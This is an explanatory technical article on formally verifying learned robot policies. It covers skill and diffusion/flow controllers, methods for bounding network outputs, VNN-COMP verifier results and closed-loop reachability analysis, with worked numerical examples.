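# Formal verification of learned robot policies built from skills and diffusion controllers

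## Skill-based and diffusion policies, and what it means to verify one

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers developed it for safety-critical hardware and software, and researchers have since tried to extend it to robots controlled by neural networks. The network is the robot's policy, a rule that turns what the robot currently senses (camera images, joint angles, often an instruction in words) into motor commands. Training fits this rule to demonstrations or rewards, and the result may have hundreds of billions of parameters, too many for anyone to check by reading.

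Two common designs for robots that handle objects affect what a proof has to cover. Many policies split a task into skills, such as grasping a cup or opening a drawer, and a higher level picks which skill runs next. Many also generate each movement with a diffusion or flow-matching network, a technique better known from image generation. The two designs are often combined, so that the higher level chooses "open the drawer" and a flow network produces the motion.

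### Skills

The usual definition of a skill comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. There a skill goes by the name of option. In the form given by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an option is a triple

o = (I, π, β)

where I is the initiation set, the states in which the skill may start; π is the controller that issues actions while the skill runs; and β(s) is the probability that the skill stops on reaching state s. A plain stop rule ("stop when the gripper has closed") is the case where β is always 0 or 1. Above the options sits a high-level policy that maps the current state to a choice of option. Under the commonest arrangement, call-and-return, the chosen option runs until it stops and only then does the high-level policy choose again, so that several hundred motor commands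 may shrink to a handful of decisions.

In practice, many methods are looser than the definition. Klissarov and colleagues note that they often let every option start anywhere, or stop it after a fixed number of steps. That may be enough for training, but a proof that a skill works must also specify where it can start. The stop condition is ambiguous too. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) points out that a skill may stop because it succeeded, ran out of time or something went wrong. Verification therefore uses two further sets: the entry set, from which the skill is proved to work, and the exit set, in which it is proved to stop. The entry set can be much smaller than the initiation set I.

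Skills can be written by hand or learned from demonstrations. In a hand-made library, an engineer names each skill ("stack block b on block c") and writes down its preconditions and effects; a block can move, for instance, only if no other block rests on it. *STAR* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) learns its skills instead. It first trains an encoder network to compress a stretch of demonstrated motion into a vector. It then finds the nearest entry in a codebook, a short list of learned vectors, subtracts that entry, and repeats the lookup on the remainder with the next codebook. The indices of the chosen entries form the skill's name, and a decoder network turns the sum of those entries back into motion. With K entries in each of D codebooks, there are K^D possible names. A second network then learns to predict the indices, coarsest first, from the camera images, the robot's joint state and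 the instruction.

A finite list of codes makes a proof only partly easier. A computer can enumerate the codes, but each one stands for a family of motions. This is because rounding a motion to the nearest code loses precision, so Li and colleagues add a continuous correction that depends on the current observation. They also draw the codes at random from a predicted distribution. *VQActFlow* (2026) mixes the two designs further by using a flow-based generator to produce the codes.

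*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a hand-written skill library helps a planner. The researchers trained flow policies of the same design on simulated block rearrangement, with each policy generating a complete skill of 256 control steps at once, and varied only how the planner specified the skill. The policy performed the intended skill in 98% of executions when given a hand-written label, and in 90% or 92% when given one of two kinds of learned code. The gap was wider on longer tasks. With labels, the planner solved at least 93% of tasks that needed up to six skills. With the better learned code, its success rate on tasks that needed two to five skills was half to three quarters of the rate with labels. When the researchers kept the labels but withheld the skills' preconditions and effects from the planner,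 success fell by 10 to 47 percentage points. Most of the library's advantage on short tasks came from knowing when a skill applies, which an entry set also specifies, with a proof.

### How a diffusion or flow policy produces an action

Demonstrators act differently in the same situation. If one steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a network that learns to output a single best action may average the two and drive into the obstacle. Generative policies avoid this by learning the distribution of demonstrated actions and sampling from it. Each sample is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions.

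Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, brought the diffusion version to robot control. During training, they add random noise to a demonstrated chunk and teach a network e to predict the noise. At run time the policy starts from a chunk of pure Gaussian noise, A^J, and applies the following update for j = J, J−1, …, 1:

A^(j−1) = α · ( A^j − γ · e(o, A^j, j) + n_j ),  with n_j drawn from N(0, σ²I)

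Here o is the observation, e(o, A^j, j) is the network's estimate of the noise still in the chunk, and n_j is a small amount of fresh noise. The numbers α, γ and σ follow a fixed schedule in j. Each pass removes some of the estimated noise from the entire chunk, and A^0 is the chunk that goes to the robot. The index j counts denoising passes, not physical time, so no pass is an event in the task. Quartey stresses this because diagrams of the process make the two easy to confuse. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but used a faster sampler at run time that needed only 10 passes, which took 0.1 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

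Flow matching replaces the noise estimate with a velocity. In the formulation of Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, training draws a noise sample ε and a number τ between 0 and 1, mixes the noise with a demonstrated chunk A as A^τ = (1−τ)ε + τA, and teaches a network v to output the direction A − ε that leads from the one to the other. Generation starts at τ = 0 with pure noise and takes K equal steps:

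A^(τ+1/K) = A^τ + (1/K) · v(o, A^τ, τ)

(Some authors run τ from 1 down to 0, which flips signs and changes nothing else.)

A one-dimensional case shows what the steps do. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the right, action +1, and half on the left, action −1. The ideal velocity is then exactly v = (tanh(τA/(1−τ)²) − A)/(1−τ), where A is the current value. With K = 4 and a noise sample of 0.6, the successive values are 0.45, 0.37, 0.49 and 1.00, and the robot goes right. Starting from −0.6 flips every sign, so the robot goes left. With K = 1, both samples end at 0 and the robot heads straight at the obstacle, because the ideal velocity at τ = 0 leads to the average of the demonstrations. This is one reason the number of steps matters. The example also suggests a difficulty for proofs, because an interval that contains both +1 and −1 also contains 0, which the four-step policy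 almost never produces.

Current systems use few steps. *MambaAct* (2026) describes ten as a common choice, and *MolmoAct2* (2026) uses ten to generate a chunk of 30 actions. Yu and colleagues use four, and their action network reads features from a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses a single step, starting from the robot's recently executed actions instead of pure noise. The action network runs once per step, so a proof about the output must follow the computation through K passes of the same network.

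A verifier must also account for the policy's random noise. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) observes that once a flow policy's observation, weights and step rule are fixed, the initial noise sample completely determines the action chunk. A verifier can therefore treat the sample as one more input to the network. The original diffusion update adds another noise input, n_j, at each pass. Because a Gaussian sample can take any value, a proof must fix the sample, restrict it to a bounded set, or settle for a probabilistic statement.

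### The closed loop

A chunk of actions is neither safe nor unsafe until it moves a robot. Verification therefore concerns the closed loop, the robot and its policy taken together:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

The vector x(k) is the state at control step k and includes whatever matters to the task, such as joint angles, speeds and the positions of nearby objects. The policy chooses the command u(k) from an observation of x(k) and, if it is a generative policy, a noise sample. The function f models the physics, and the disturbance w(k) stands for everything f leaves out. The exact value of w(k) is unknown, but it is usually assumed to stay within a known bounded set. For robots that operate beside people, *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) assumes bounds of this type on how fast a person can move and on how wrong the position sensors can be.

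Chunks complicate the model slightly. In one benchmark, the policy of Yu and colleagues predicts 16 actions and executes eight before taking a new observation, so the eighth command is based on an observation seven steps old. A faithful model has to include the unexecuted commands in its state. It should also include the computing delay, which in that system had a median of 216 milliseconds per chunk on one simulated benchmark. The skills of Matoses Gimenez and colleagues are an extreme case, since all 256 commands follow from a single observation.

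Checking a policy alone is easier than checking the closed loop of policy and robot. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call these step-wise and multi-step verification. In their step-wise example, a mobile robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the network must not select "forward" for any sensor reading within a stated error of the nominal one. This check needs no model of the robot. Multi-step verification checks whether any run from a given set of starting states ends in a collision. A policy can pass the step-wise check at every step and still fail the multi-step one, because small errors add up.

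### A robot small enough to compute by hand

Take a robot with a single coordinate x that moves by

x' = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.05

where x' is the next position. Skill A is a network with one neuron, u = −0.5 ReLU(x − 1). The function ReLU(y) is the larger of y and 0, a standard building block of neural networks. The skill may start anywhere in the interval [2, 4] and must bring the robot close to x = 1, where skill B takes over. In the terms of the options definition, [2, 4] is the initiation set and the neuron is the controller; a step count or a threshold on x could serve as the stop condition. How close is close enough depends on the entry set of skill B.

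The neuron is active to the right of 1, where substituting u into the equation gives x' − 1 = 0.5(x − 1) + w. Each step halves the distance to 1, give or take 0.05. Without disturbance, a robot starting at x = 4 moves to 2.5, then 1.75, then 1.375. The neuron outputs zero to the left of 1, so only the disturbance moves the robot there. A steady push of −0.05 would carry it further left at every step, so skill A can bring the robot near 1 but cannot keep it there.

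### What one can ask of a robot

A safety requirement specifies an unsafe region that the state must never enter. For example, the arm must never reach into the space reserved for the operator. A robot that stands still will often satisfy such a requirement, so safety alone is seldom enough. A reach-avoid requirement adds a goal region that the robot must reach while staying out of the unsafe one. For example, the robot must put the mug on the shelf without its gripper ever touching the lamp.

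Longer instructions call for temporal logic. Linear temporal logic combines yes-or-no facts about the state using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time, chiefly "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Reach-avoid becomes (not b) until (g and not b), where b means being in the unsafe region and g means being at the goal. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and must visit the break room at least once. A variant, signal temporal logic, adds numbers and time windows, as in "the gripper force drops below 5 newtons within 2 seconds". It also measures how far a run is from violating the requirement, or how badly it violates it.

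Formulas do not always mean what their writers intended. Quartey discusses "eventually (kitchen and eventually fridge)", which reads like an order to visit the kitchen first and the fridge second. A robot that goes to the fridge, then the kitchen, then the fridge again also satisfies the formula, so a proof would succeed even though the person who gave the order might not want that route.

### Kinds of guarantee

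A hard guarantee covers every starting state and every disturbance in a stated set. For skill A, the largest possible position after one step is 2.5 + 0.05, so "the robot is at or below 2.55 after one step" holds for all starts in [2, 4] and all permitted disturbances. The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the real floor can push the robot by 0.2, which is more than the model permits, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the robot.

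A probabilistic guarantee gives a probability calculated from a model that specifies the distribution of the disturbance w. Suppose w is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05. Then a robot at x = 4 ends its next step beyond 2.525 with probability exactly one quarter. This calculation requires no experiment, but its accuracy depends on the assumed distribution.

A statistical guarantee is based on samples. Suppose skill A succeeds in all of 300 runs, with starts and disturbances drawn independently from an unknown distribution. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the probability of 300 successes would be less than 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) gives a bound of this kind for a small flow-matching policy, Pr[S ≤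 q] ≥ 1 − α, which means that the error score S on a new case is at most a threshold q with probability at least 1 − α. Terms vary between authors, as that title shows, and Marzari and colleagues use "probabilistic" for both model-based and sample-based methods.

The weak point of a statistical guarantee is its assumption that new cases resemble the old ones. Conformal prediction, a popular way to obtain such guarantees, requires the old and new data to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) cautions that data from robots under feedback control often violate this condition. Even small differences between old and new cases can matter. The policies of Yu and colleagues averaged 96.1% success on a standard set of simulated tasks, but only 45.1% without retraining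 on versions with altered objects and surroundings.

### Proof, testing and the search for failures

Manganaris and colleagues define the verification problem as showing that, for all initial states in a set I, the policy generates only trajectories that satisfy the specification φ. Testing runs the robot, or a simulation of it, from only some of those states. Ten thousand successful runs of skill A cover ten thousand of the infinitely many pairs of a starting point and a disturbance sequence, so they could miss a failure that occurs only in a small part of [2, 4].

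Falsification searches for a starting state from which the policy breaks the requirement, rather than trying to prove that none exists. The search is guided, unlike random testing, because an optimiser can use the score from signal temporal logic to move from runs that barely pass towards runs that fail. The method requires much less of the network and the robot model than a proof does. One counterexample is enough to show that the policy breaks the requirement, but failing to find one does not prove that the policy meets it. Run-time monitoring instead watches the robot in operation and can halt it when something goes wrong.

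Proof is useful despite these less demanding options because sampling misses rare failures, and in a robot that works next to people a rare failure may be the one that matters. But proof is hard to scale. Generative motion planners have millions of neurons, while according to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, methods that push whole sets of states through a neural controller were limited in 2025 to networks of some hundreds, because the computed sets grow too loose in larger ones.

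## Bounding a neural network's output over a set of inputs

Almost every proof about a neural controller relies on computing an enclosure, which is a set that contains the network's output f(x) for every input x in a given box (a lower and an upper limit for each input variable). If the enclosure contains only safe commands, the network is safe on the whole box. The result is inconclusive if the enclosure includes unsafe commands, because the network may never produce them. Bounding methods differ in how long they take and how far their enclosures extend beyond the network's actual outputs.

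A standard network alternates affine layers, which compute Wx + b, with activation functions such as ReLU. The trouble starts at a ReLU neuron whose input can be negative or positive, because the function bends at zero. Skill A, the one-neuron controller of the previous section, shows this if the robot may start anywhere in [0, 3] instead of [2, 4]. Without the disturbance, its next position is

x' = x − 0.5 ReLU(z), where z = x − 1 lies in [−1, 2]

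Starts in [0, 1] stay put and starts in [1, 3] end in [1, 2], so the true range of x' is [0, 2].

### Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Interval arithmetic keeps a separate lower and upper bound for each neuron. If a layer's inputs have centre c and half-widths r, the outputs of Wx + b have centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. This takes little more computation than running the network twice, but it discards every relation between neurons. In the example, ReLU(z) lies in [0, 2], so the computed range of x' is [0 − 1, 3 − 0] = [−1, 3], which is twice as wide as the true range. The robot could reach −1 only if it started at 0 and received the command for a start at 3.

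A zonotope preserves some of those relations. It is a set of the form

Z = { c + Gβ : every β_k lies in [−1, 1] }

with a centre c and a matrix G whose columns are the generators. Each β_k is an unknown number that all coordinates share, so two neurons that depend on the same β_k rise and fall together. Coordinate j ranges over c_j ± Σ_k |G_jk|. An affine layer gives exactly the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generators WG. A ReLU neuron with l ≥ 0 leaves its input unchanged, and one with u ≤ 0 outputs zero. For a neuron that crosses zero, the relaxation in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* is

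y = λz + μ + μβ_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

This is a sloping strip of height 2μ around the ReLU graph, and it adds one new generator per crossing neuron. In the example, λ = 2/3 and μ = 1/3. Writing x = 1.5 + 1.5β₁ gives ReLU(z) = 2/3 + β₁ + β₂/3 and x' = 7/6 + β₁ − β₂/6, so the computed range is [0, 2.33].

Linear bounds of the CROWN kind, named after a method from 2018, enclose the neuron between two lines that need not be parallel:

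αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

The computation works backwards from the output to be bounded. Layer by layer, it replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, according to the sign of its coefficient, until it has a single linear function of the inputs, a·x + d. The maximum of that function over a box with centre c and half-widths r is a·c + |a|·r + d. For x' the upper bound is 3 − α and the lower bound is 0, so α = 1 gives exactly [0, 2].

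The table compares the methods on this neuron. The area listed for each method is that of the region it allows in the plane of z and ReLU(z). The true graph is a bent line, which has no area.

| Method | Area allowed | Range of ReLU(z) | Range of x' |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Interval | 6 | [0, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| Zonotope | 2 | [−0.67, 2] | [0, 2.33] |
| Linear, α = 0 | 3 | [0, 2] | [0, 3] |
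| Linear, α = 1 | 1.5 | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |

The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. Setting α = 0 gives an exact bound on the neuron's own output, while α = 1 gives an exact bound on the robot's next position. Current tools therefore tune the slopes by gradient ascent for each property.

### Splitting and exact methods

With two or more crossing neurons, even the best slopes can leave a gap. Take the function

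g(z) = ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − 0.5)

on [−1, 1]. Its graph is a tent that rises from 0 at z = 0 to 0.5 at z = 0.5 and returns to 0 at z = 1. The best upper bound that the lines above can give is 0.75, so they cannot prove that g stays below 0.6.

Branch-and-bound closes the gap by splitting the problem. For z ≤ 0, both neurons are off and g is 0. For z ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs z, and a slope of 0.5 for the second gives an upper bound of exactly 0.5, so one split is enough to prove the property. In general, the algorithm bounds each piece, discards the pieces it can prove and splits the rest, while a separate search looks for a counterexample. The algorithm can split the input box or the on/off state of a neuron. Splitting inputs works well when there are only a few, but tools usually split neurons for images, which have thousands of pixels.

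Exact methods hand the case distinction to a general solver. In mixed-integer programming, a variable a that must be 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is on:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The solver then searches for an input that violates the property. Given unlimited time, it either finds one or proves that none exists. Branch-and-bound over all the neurons of a ReLU network can give the same guarantee.

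The time needed may be enormous, since n crossing neurons have up to 2^n on/off patterns. Marzari and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and others that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every ReLU network would also give a fast method for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. We can see why by turning a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a verification problem. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. When every input is 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all clause neurons. Its second is the sum of the tent functions g(p), g(q) and so on, which is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. The clauses are satisfiable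 exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so a method that can verify such networks, which have a single hidden layer, can also solve 3-SAT.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and actual instances may be much easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved the whole benchmark.

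### What makes bounds loose or costly

The excess grows from layer to layer. For a neuron with range [−r, r], the zonotope's error term μ is r/4, so doubling the range doubles the error. The excess from one layer also widens the ranges in the next, so more of those ranges cross zero, and each one that does adds its own error.

Smooth activation functions such as tanh have no straight pieces, so no finite number of splits makes a linear bound exact. General-purpose bounds can also be very loose on the range that matters. For example, one common bound places tanh(x) between 0 and x. For x in [2, 3], this allows values from 0 to 3, although the true values lie between 0.96 and 1.00. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, instead fit quadratic inequalities to sample points of the curve on the range in question. An inequality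 that holds at the sample points may fail between them, so they then verify each one over the whole range, using a polynomial approximation of tanh with a known error bound. Their method makes the optimisation problem for the whole network larger.

At run time, batch normalisation scales and shifts activations by fixed constants, so it is an affine layer. Layer normalisation is harder to bound because it divides by the standard deviation of the current activations, which varies over the input box. If the lower bound on that deviation is close to zero, the bound on the quotient becomes very large.

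Attention, the central operation of transformer networks, multiplies uncertain quantities by each other and passes the products through the softmax function, which involves exponentials and division. Products are hard to bound tightly even in one dimension. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x · x in [−1, 1], while the true range is [0, 1]. Attention has also exposed errors in verification tools. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the competition version of the verifier Marabou was unsound on vision transformers, because the optimisation software it relied on could report that no counterexample existed where one was to be expected.

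### What the tools can solve

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics card, won in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. A two-person team produced Vibecheck in two months by having an AI coding tool write the program.

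The table shows how many instances α,β-CROWN solved, by proof or counterexample, on selected benchmarks. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Time limits given as averages are the 2026 averages.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
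| Cersyve, safety conditions for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 90 s on average | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
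| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 43 of 45 | 36 of 45 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved every instance on a network with 138 million parameters, where some properties let only one pixel change, but fewer than two thirds on transformers about two thousand times smaller. Those transformers had already been simplified to two or three layers, with batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation. On the traffic-sign networks, whose activations jump between −1 and +1, tools found counterexamples but did not prove any property in either year. The rise on CIFAR-100 may be partly due to an easier set of images, since the benchmark picks them at random.

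SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant in 2026, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then computes optimised linear bounds, without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, while several tools that use splitting proved all 139.

A verifier can return "proved" for a property that is false. One 2025 benchmark had 50 instances with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and two tools wrongly returned "proved" on 18 and 12 of them. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs in finite precision. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. In 2026 a tool named ACT returned "proved" for all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result is hard to interpret because the benchmark's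 designers had removed nearly all images with counterexamples, so a false proof could easily escape notice, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Training a network to be easier to bound

Instead of improving the verifier, one can change the network. Set-based training sends a whole set through the network at each training step and penalises the width of the resulting enclosure. In one version, the quantity to minimise is

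L = L_task + κ · max(0, ρ − ρ_target)

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, ρ is the average width of the output zonotopes, suitably scaled, and κ is a weight that grows while ρ exceeds its target. The width is a sum of absolute generator entries, so gradient descent can reduce it like any other loss.

Changing the weights and bias of the neuron from the start of this section can reduce or remove its error term μ, which is 1/3 for the input range [−1, 2]. Halving the incoming weights and the bias shrinks the range to [−0.5, 1] and μ to 1/6. Raising the original bias by 1 instead moves the range to [0, 3], where the neuron no longer crosses zero and μ is 0. Ordinary training does not specifically favour such weights. Adversarial training, which adds the worst individual inputs found, makes the network's true outputs vary less but does not directly penalise the amount by which the enclosure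 overestimates their range. Researchers have applied set-based training to the small action network of a visuomotor flow policy.

Training for provable robustness tends to reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report figures for image classifiers trained with a related interval-based method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network trained to tolerate pixel changes of 2/255 classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer robust for 66.0%. With the same design trained for changes of 8/255, accuracy was 57.2% and the provably robust share was 35.5%. Across all six networks in that benchmark, about 5% of verification runs were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. A robot policy trained this way might likewise become easier to verify but worse at its task, so both need measuring.

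### From image classifiers to controllers

The image benchmarks test a small box around one picture, often with each pixel free to move by 1/255 of its range. A controller must work throughout a region of states, so the VGG-16 result does not imply that a controller with 138 million parameters can be verified. Cutting each side of a six-dimensional region into ten pieces gives a million boxes, and at 100 seconds per box the check would take over three years on one machine. Branch-and-bound can use larger boxes where the network behaves simply, but the number of boxes still grows with dimension. The Cersyve benchmark covers whole regions of state space, but its networks, including the robot model, have only a few thousand parameters.

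The property is also less demanding for a classifier. The bounds on its scores can be very loose as long as they show that the correct class always scores highest. When a controller runs in closed loop, any looseness in the bounds on its command enlarges the computed set of next states, which is the input to the following step. The calculation must include the robot's physics as well. For one quadrotor benchmark, the designers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network so that the verifier would have to handle only one kind of nonlinearity. The resulting proof applies to this substitute model of the quadrotor's motion, not to the original equations.

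The gap is wider still for camera inputs, because a box of pixel values contains mostly images that no camera position would produce, and a tiny movement changes many pixels at once. MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark for indoor robots, converts camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree into pixel ranges. In 2026 the best tools solved 99 of its 100 instances, but a moving robot leaves such a range almost immediately.

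## Computing the states a neural controller can reach

Forward reachability analysis extends the bounds on a single network pass to the closed loop of robot and policy, following whole sets of states in place of single ones. It starts from the set of all permitted starting states and computes one enclosure per control step, each containing every state that the closed loop can be in at that step. A round goes as follows:

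1. Bound the policy's command over the current set.
2. Push the set, together with those commands, through the model of the robot's physics.
3. Enlarge the result by the permitted disturbances.
4. Compare the new set with the unsafe and goal regions, then start again from it.

A safety proof requires every computed set to miss the unsafe region. A proof that the robot reaches its goal requires one of the sets to lie entirely inside the goal region, because if the set only overlaps the region, some runs may miss it. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) write out the short induction that shows the method is sound. If the current enclosure contains every true state, then its image contains every true next state. Excess in the enclosure can therefore prevent a proof but not invalidate one.

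### Two steps by hand

Skill A moves a robot by x' = x + u + w, where u = −0.5 ReLU(x − 1), |w| ≤ 0.05 and x starts in [2, 4]. Its neuron is active throughout that interval, so the motion reduces to x' = 0.5x + 0.5 + w. If we make this substitution before computing ranges, the next position lies in [1.45, 2.55]. The neuron is still active on that interval, and repeating the calculation gives [1.175, 1.825] for the following step.

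A cruder calculation bounds the command u first and then treats it as independent of the position x. For x in [2, 4], u lies in [−1.5, −0.5], so x' lies between 2 − 1.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 and 4 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 3.55. In the second round, x − 1 lies in [−0.55, 2.55], so u lies in [−1.275, 0] and x' in [−0.875, 3.6].

| Step | Tracking the link between x and u | Independent intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [2, 4] | [2, 4] |
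| 1 | [1.45, 2.55] | [0.45, 3.55] |
| 2 | [1.175, 1.825] | [−0.875, 3.6] |
| 3 | [1.0375, 1.4625] | [−2.225, 3.65] |

Suppose there is a wall at x = 0 and the goal region is [0.9, 1.5]. The first calculation proves that the robot is in the goal region after three steps and has not touched the wall. The second proves neither, because its sets extend past the wall from step 2 on. The collision in the second calculation is a spurious behaviour, which means that the enclosure allows it but the real robot cannot produce it. It appears because the enclosure pairs positions with commands meant for other positions.

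### Lost dependencies and the wrapping effect

The cruder calculation ignores how the command depends on the robot's position. Skill A pushes hardest where the robot is furthest away, which halves the width of the true set at each step (before the disturbance adds 0.1). When the calculation ignores this dependence, feedback makes the enclosure wider, because the spread of the commands is added to the spread of the positions. In the first step, the width grows by half instead of halving.

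Excess also comes from the shape of the stored set. A square with corners (±1, ±1) that rotates by 45 degrees at every step returns to its starting position after eight steps. A method that can store only upright boxes must enclose each rotated box in a new one √2 times as wide, so after eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the true set. This is called the wrapping effect, and it matters for robots because the coordinates of a swinging arm or a tilting drone constantly mix in this way. Xie and Alanwar observed it in a simulated loop with a sigmoid in its feedback. The true sets shrank to a point, but the computed ones diverged once the stored box was about 1 wide.

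A linear map turns a zonotope into exactly another zonotope, so rotating one introduces no over-approximation. Physical dynamics and neural networks are nonlinear, so the tools need richer set representations to handle them.

### Taylor models

The physics of a robot is usually a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u). The controller reads the state at regular intervals and holds its command constant in between, so a proof has to cover the motion between readings as well. A Taylor model encloses that motion with a polynomial plus an interval:

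x(τ) ∈ p(x₀, τ) + I

Here x₀ is the state at the start of a short time step, τ is the time since then, and I bounds everything the polynomial p leaves out. Because p is written in terms of x₀, it preserves the dependencies between coordinates.

The tool has to guess I and then prove the guess right. Take ẋ = −x with x₀ in [1, 2] and a step of 0.1 seconds, and let p = x₀ − x₀τ. Suppose the tool guesses I = [−0.02, 0.02]. Putting p + I into the right-hand side and integrating over time gives p, plus x₀τ²/2, plus an error of at most 0.1 × 0.02. The difference from p lies in [−0.002, 0.012], which is inside the guess, so by a fixed-point theorem the true solution must stay in p + I. A first guess of [−0.005, 0.005] would have failed because the difference would reach 0.0105, and the tool would have widened the guess and tried again. Repeating such steps produces a tube around all possible motions,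 called a flowpipe.

At each reading, the tool bounds the network's command in terms of the same variables and continues the computation. Shen and Chou (2026) point out in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that a Taylor model with a linear polynomial is the same as a pair of linear network bounds with equal slopes. If the network bounds have equal slopes, the set can pass from physics to network and back without being converted to a box.

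The amount of computation depends on the number of terms in the polynomial. A polynomial of degree 3 in 13 variables (a drone's 12 state variables and time) can have 560 terms for each state variable. With 72 state variables and time, it can have 70,300. Lower-degree polynomials take less computation but leave more of the curvature in the interval I, which does not record dependencies between variables.

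### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope adds products of shared unknowns to an ordinary zonotope:

{ c + Σ_i (Π_l α_l^E(l,i)) G_i + Σ_j β_j H_j : all α_l and β_j in [−1, 1] }

The exponents E(l,i) are whole numbers, and the last sum is the ordinary part. With a single unknown α, the points (α, α²) form an arc of a parabola, a curved set that no ordinary zonotope can represent. If x = α, the product x · x becomes α², which is never negative, although its interval bound includes negative values. Sums and products of such sets can be computed exactly.

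Exact expressions also grow quickly here, because squaring one with h terms can produce h(h + 1)/2 terms. Tools therefore keep merging small terms into independent ones, which again discards dependencies.

Functions such as tanh are not polynomials, so a verification tool must replace them with a polynomial and an error bound. Most tools use a Taylor expansion, which is most accurate at the centre of the set. Xie and Alanwar show that this fails on wide sets. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is smooth for every real x, but its denominator is zero at the complex numbers ±iπ, so its Taylor expansion around 0 converges only for |x| < π. If a controller switches between modes using a sharper sigmoid, such as one applied to x/0.25, the limit shrinks to about 0.79. Beyond that limit, adding terms makes the bound worse. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function across the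 whole interval.

On a standard benchmark (a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight), the Taylor and Chebyshev methods agreed to eight digits for the published starting set. When Xie and Alanwar enlarged that set, the Taylor version with polynomials of degree 4 failed at 76 times the original width and the Chebyshev version at 102 times. Raising the Taylor degree to 8 did not help. The choice of polynomial seems to matter for wide starting sets and sharp switching, and hardly at all elsewhere. Their proofs cover a model that advances in discrete steps, not the motion between steps.

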